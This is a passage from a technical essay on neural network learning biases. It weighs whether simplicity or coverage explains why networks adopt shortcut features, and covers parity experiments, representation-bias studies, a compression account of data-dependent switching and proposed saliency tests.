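Parity allows a cleaner test of complexity, because its difficulty depends on the number of inputs involved. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) gave a network strings of $+1$s and $-1$s. The parity of one group of inputs always gave the label. The parity of a smaller, separate group served as the shortcut and agreed with the label with probability $\lambda$. They could vary the shortcut's complexity through the size of its group and its coverage through $\lambda$.

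They derived a formula for how strongly the first gradient pushes the network towards each feature. For the shortcut, the push is proportional to $\lambda - \tfrac12$ times a factor that shrinks quickly as the group gets larger. For the core feature, the formula has $\tfrac12$ in place of $\lambda - \tfrac12$. Coverage and complexity are therefore separate factors in the formula, multiplied together.

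Suppose there are 51 inputs, the core feature uses ten of them and $\lambda = 0.9$. By this formula, the push towards a four-input shortcut is about 600 times as strong as the push towards the core feature, although the shortcut is wrong for one example in ten. For an eight-input shortcut, it is about five times as strong. Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the push towards either shortcut by a factor of four. In this range, a shortcut's complexity affects the push much more than its coverage does.

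Once the network has learned the shortcut, it makes smaller errors on most examples, so less gradient remains for the core feature. Qiu and colleagues calculate that the core feature's gradient shrinks to $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ of what it would be without the shortcut, which is 36% at $\lambda = 0.9$ and 4% at $\lambda = 0.99$. In their experiments, simpler shortcuts and stronger correlations both delayed learning of the core feature, although correlation strength made little difference below a threshold. Given unlimited data, the networks learned the core feature perfectly even at $\lambda = 0.99$.

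The networks used mostly separate neurons for the two features. When $\lambda$ was around 0.6, the shortcut's neurons faded as the core feature took over. When $\lambda$ was high, the network kept them even after long training with a penalty on the weights. This is awkward for Pope's hypothesis, because the core feature's circuit has higher coverage (it is right for every training example, and the shortcut isn't) yet doesn't replace the shortcut's. Qiu and colleagues explain that until the network is completely confident in the core feature, the shortcut still reduces the loss on the many examples where it is right.

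In these studies, the two features compete to predict one label. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) removed the competition by training networks with a separate output for each feature. In the simplest experiment, each example had 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was the parity of four others. The networks learned to compute both with perfect accuracy on new data.

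The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer's activity each feature explained. According to a later paper by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*, the easy feature explained more than 50% and the hard one only about 5%. They differed this much even though both did the same job and the last layer used each for a simple yes-or-no answer.

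Part of the difference came from learning order. Networks learn the easy feature almost at once, and its share of the variation then grows while they learn the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but remained. They found that the number of ways to compute a feature also contributed. An input can be copied in essentially one way, but parity can be built from several combinations of simpler steps, each of which produces a different pattern of activity. When they trained the hard feature first and counted all of these patterns, the gap disappeared and sometimes slightly reversed.

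Lampinen and colleagues also varied frequency and complexity together. Each network had to report two easy and two hard features. One easy and one hard feature appeared in 50% of the examples, and the other two each appeared in 10%. At both levels of difficulty, the rarer feature explained less of the variation. In an argument close to Pope's, they suggest that common features effectively receive more gradient updates, so networks learn them earlier.

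However, the measure itself accounts for part of this result. A feature present in half of the examples has a variance of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, compared with $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ for one present in a tenth. Even if the network represented both with equally strong signals, the rare feature would explain only about a third as much of the variation.

Frequency also isn't quite the same as coverage. A circuit that detects the rare feature is right on every example, including the 90% where the feature is absent. Always answering "absent" would be right on those 90% too, so the circuit improves on that simpler answer only in the remaining 10%. A circuit's gain over a simpler answer may therefore predict reinforcement better than its coverage does.

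The general pattern had exceptions. In one experiment, image networks with residual connections, which let signals skip layers, represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier and they learned it sooner. Networks trained with Adam and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, ended up with a slight bias towards the hard feature. So how strongly a network represents a feature also depends on details of its architecture and optimiser that simplicity and coverage don't capture.

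### When the simplest feature takes over

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) provides the clearest evidence that simplicity matters when coverage is high for every feature. The study used datasets with several features that each predicted the label, and measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the two labels using that feature alone. In one dataset, the simplest feature needed one piece, while the others each had five bands with alternating labels and needed four.

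The researchers trained several kinds of network and then scrambled one set of features at a time in the test data. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC fell to 0.5 when they scrambled only the simplest feature, but stayed at 1.0 when they scrambled all the complex ones. The networks therefore used none of the complex features, and adding more of them made no difference.

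A circuit based on a complex feature could also have handled much of the training set, so coverage can't easily explain such a complete preference. Reinforcement may still be part of the mechanism, with simplicity determining which feature is reinforced. The network would learn the simplest feature first, and its errors would then almost disappear, leaving little gradient to strengthen anything else.

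In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such experiments depend on artificial datasets because there is no general definition of a feature. They define features for networks with one hidden layer and show that these networks have a simplicity bias.

But a network doesn't always use a simple shortcut. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) varied the complexity of the true rule, measured roughly by the degree of the polynomial that describes the boundary between the labels. A network of fixed size relied more on the shortcut as the rule became more complex. When the rule was simple, the network didn't depend on the shortcut, even if the shortcut was closely linked to the true feature. Larger networks also relied less on the shortcut. So the difference in complexity between the two features matters, as well as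 the simplicity of the shortcut.

Shortcuts are a problem for both of the original explanations. They are simple and have high coverage, yet they can fail badly on new data when the relation between the feature they rely on and the label changes.

### How the amount of data decides

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine simplicity and accuracy in one sum. They treat learning as a way to store the training labels in as few bits as possible. We first store a model, and then whatever extra information we need to recover the labels from the model's predictions. For a model $p$ and $N$ examples, the expected total is

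$$L(p) + N\,\ell(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the model's description and $\ell(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label. The first term doesn't depend on the amount of data, while the second grows with every example. With little data, the shortest total comes from a simple model that makes many mistakes. With more data, a longer and more accurate model pays for itself. The switch from model 1 to a more complex model 2 comes at

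$$N^* = \frac{L(p_2) - L(p_1)}{\ell(p_1) - \ell(p_2)}$$

For example, suppose a shortcut is right 90% of the time and the true rule 99% of the time. If each model's confidence matches its accuracy, a label takes on average 0.47 extra bits with the shortcut and 0.08 with the rule. If the rule's description is 1,000 bits longer, the switch from shortcut to rule comes at about 2,600 examples. If the shortcut is instead right 95% of the time, the switch comes at about 4,900.

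Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digit's colour was a simpler but less reliable clue than its shape. As the theory predicts, the networks relied on colour when they had few training examples and on shape when they had many, so in this case more data made them more robust.

In another version, each image had a small watermark along its right edge that helped predict the label in the training data. To use the watermarks, the network had to memorise many patterns. Networks relied on shape at intermediate training set sizes, but with more data they switched to the watermarks, which would fail under new conditions. A shortcut can therefore be more complex than the true rule, in which case a simplicity bias helps the network avoid the shortcut while data are limited. According to the formula and the paper's text,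 using more watermark patterns delays the switch, though one figure caption contradicts this.

The researchers compared the predicted switching points with those of trained networks for many combinations of settings and found a correlation of 0.976. The trained networks shifted gradually from one feature to the other, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

The correlation is less direct evidence for a preference for short descriptions than it appears. $L(p)$ can't be calculated exactly, so Marty and colleagues estimated it from how quickly a network learns each feature alone, adding up the extra loss on successive examples before the network has learned the feature. A "simple" feature is then one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The experiment usefully shows that learning speeds for separate features predict which feature a network will use when both are present.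 But learning speed may depend on how many examples reinforce the same weights, so the measure doesn't separate simplicity from coverage.

Coverage also affects the second term. When one model predicts more labels correctly than another, its advantage in $\ell(p)$ counts once for each training example. In this account, predicting the outcome requires both simplicity and coverage, and the size of the training set determines their relative weight.

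Other mechanisms would produce the same switch. Without any reinforcement, a learner that draws random networks and keeps those that fit would also start with simple functions and move to more accurate ones as data accumulate, if random weights tend to produce functions with short descriptions. The weight model switches too. Suppose the true feature has a strength of 0.1 and is right for every example, while a shortcut has a strength of 0.2 and is right for 90% of them. Each example again has a private weight, and the shortcut pushes the output away from the target where it is wrong.

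With 100 examples, the smallest-norm solution gets 0.33 from the true feature and 0.43 from the shortcut. On a new example where they disagree, the output is $0.33 - 0.43 = -0.10$, which has the wrong sign. With 1,000 examples in the same proportions, the contributions are 0.79 and 0.16, and the output is correct. The sign changes at about 150 examples. In the smaller set, the solution uses private weights to memorise most of what the shortcut gets wrong. This takes a larger norm as the number of exceptions grows, just as it does for a network that memorises a table.

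So a switch at the predicted amount of data is consistent with explanations based on short descriptions, small weights or reinforcement by many examples. To tell these explanations apart, we need to look inside the network or design data for which they predict different results.

### Pope's proposed tests

Pope's two tests look inside the network. Both use saliency, which measures how much a neuron contributes to a particular output. For the first, he proposed plotting each neuron's median saliency over all the examples at each stage of training. The plot should become increasingly skewed as general circuits form.

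The median is poor at detecting gradual mergers. If a neuron matters for 40% of the examples and does nothing for the rest, its median saliency is zero, the same as for a neuron that stores one example. A circuit would have to matter for at least half of the training set to show up in the plot. Either the average saliency or the number of examples on which each neuron matters would reveal smaller gains in coverage.

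A general circuit may also occupy many neurons. The circuit for addition modulo 113 uses several frequencies, and many neurons contribute to most of its answers. When such a circuit forms, the medians might rise across the whole network without the plot becoming more skewed. The second test, deleting the most salient neurons, can fail if a network contains two complete solutions, as in the experiment with digits and background patterns. Deleting one solution may do little harm even though both have high coverage.

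Lampinen and colleagues (2025) give another reason for caution. Most individual neurons in their networks responded to the easy feature, and even the neurons that carried information about the hard one usually had more of their activity explained by the easy one. Sorting neurons by their activity could therefore miss the circuit for the hard feature, although the network used it without error. Saliency should suffer less from this problem because it measures effects on the output. In their 2024 experiments, changing the activity along the hard feature's direction changed the answer for that feature alone, and this took a much smaller change than for the easy feature, so a weak signal in the activity can have a large effect on the output.

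Even clear results wouldn't separate the two explanations, because a preference for simplicity could also produce them. If it replaced a memorised table with one compact rule, more outputs would depend on the same neurons, and deleting them would do more damage. Pope recognised this limit and suggested also finding a general circuit and a set of shallow circuits that make the same predictions, then recording the gradients each receives. Modular addition would be a good task for this test, since researchers can already separate its general circuit from the memorised answers. But this test is limited too, because in the weight model the shared weight receives a larger gradient than each private weight, and training also reaches the smallest norm by following that gradient.

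### A test that could tell them apart

A better test would compare two solutions that both fit every training example and differ in only one of the two properties. If one solution makes mistakes on the training data, any reasonable learner, whatever its bias, has grounds to reject it.

| Comparison | If only coverage matters | If only simplicity matters |
|---|---|---|
| One circuit for all examples, or two circuits for half each, with equal total complexity | the single circuit wins | no preference |
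| Two circuits that each serve all examples, one simpler than the other | no preference | the simpler circuit wins |
| The same training set, with some examples repeated more often | circuits for the repeated examples gain | no lasting change |

The experiments in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* come close to the comparison in the second row, and the networks relied entirely on the simpler feature. This is strong evidence that coverage is not the only cause.

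The comparison in the first row is harder to set up. Each input could contain two groups of bits. The label could be worked out from the first group using a single rule that works for every example, or from the second using one of two shorter rules, with an extra bit indicating which applies. Testing the network on new examples where the two groups give different labels would show which solution it had learned.

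Making both solutions equally complex is difficult because measures of complexity often disagree. Researchers could sample random networks that fit the training data, using very small networks or the sampling method of Pakman and colleagues, and adjust the lengths of the rules until each solution appears in about half of them. The two solutions would then be equally simple as measured by their share of weight space, in a learner that receives no reinforcement. If gradient descent on the same data still favoured the single rule, training would be adding a bias towards it.

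That preference might be for small weights, so the researchers would also have to compare the weight norm each solution needs to reach the same confidence, as Varma and colleagues did for modular addition. If the norms were equal and the network still learned the single rule, the most natural explanation would be that training reinforced that rule's circuit because of its higher coverage. The network might instead learn the two shorter rules because each is easier to find and useful alone, as the low-hanging fruit account predicts.

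Repeating some training examples would further test the role of reinforcement, because it makes training strengthen a circuit more often without changing which functions fit the data. In the weight model, repetition has no lasting effect when training runs to the end without weight decay. If a deep network trained the same way learned a different rule after some examples were repeated, a preference for simple functions among those that fit couldn't explain the change. The frequency of reinforcement would have to be part of the cause.
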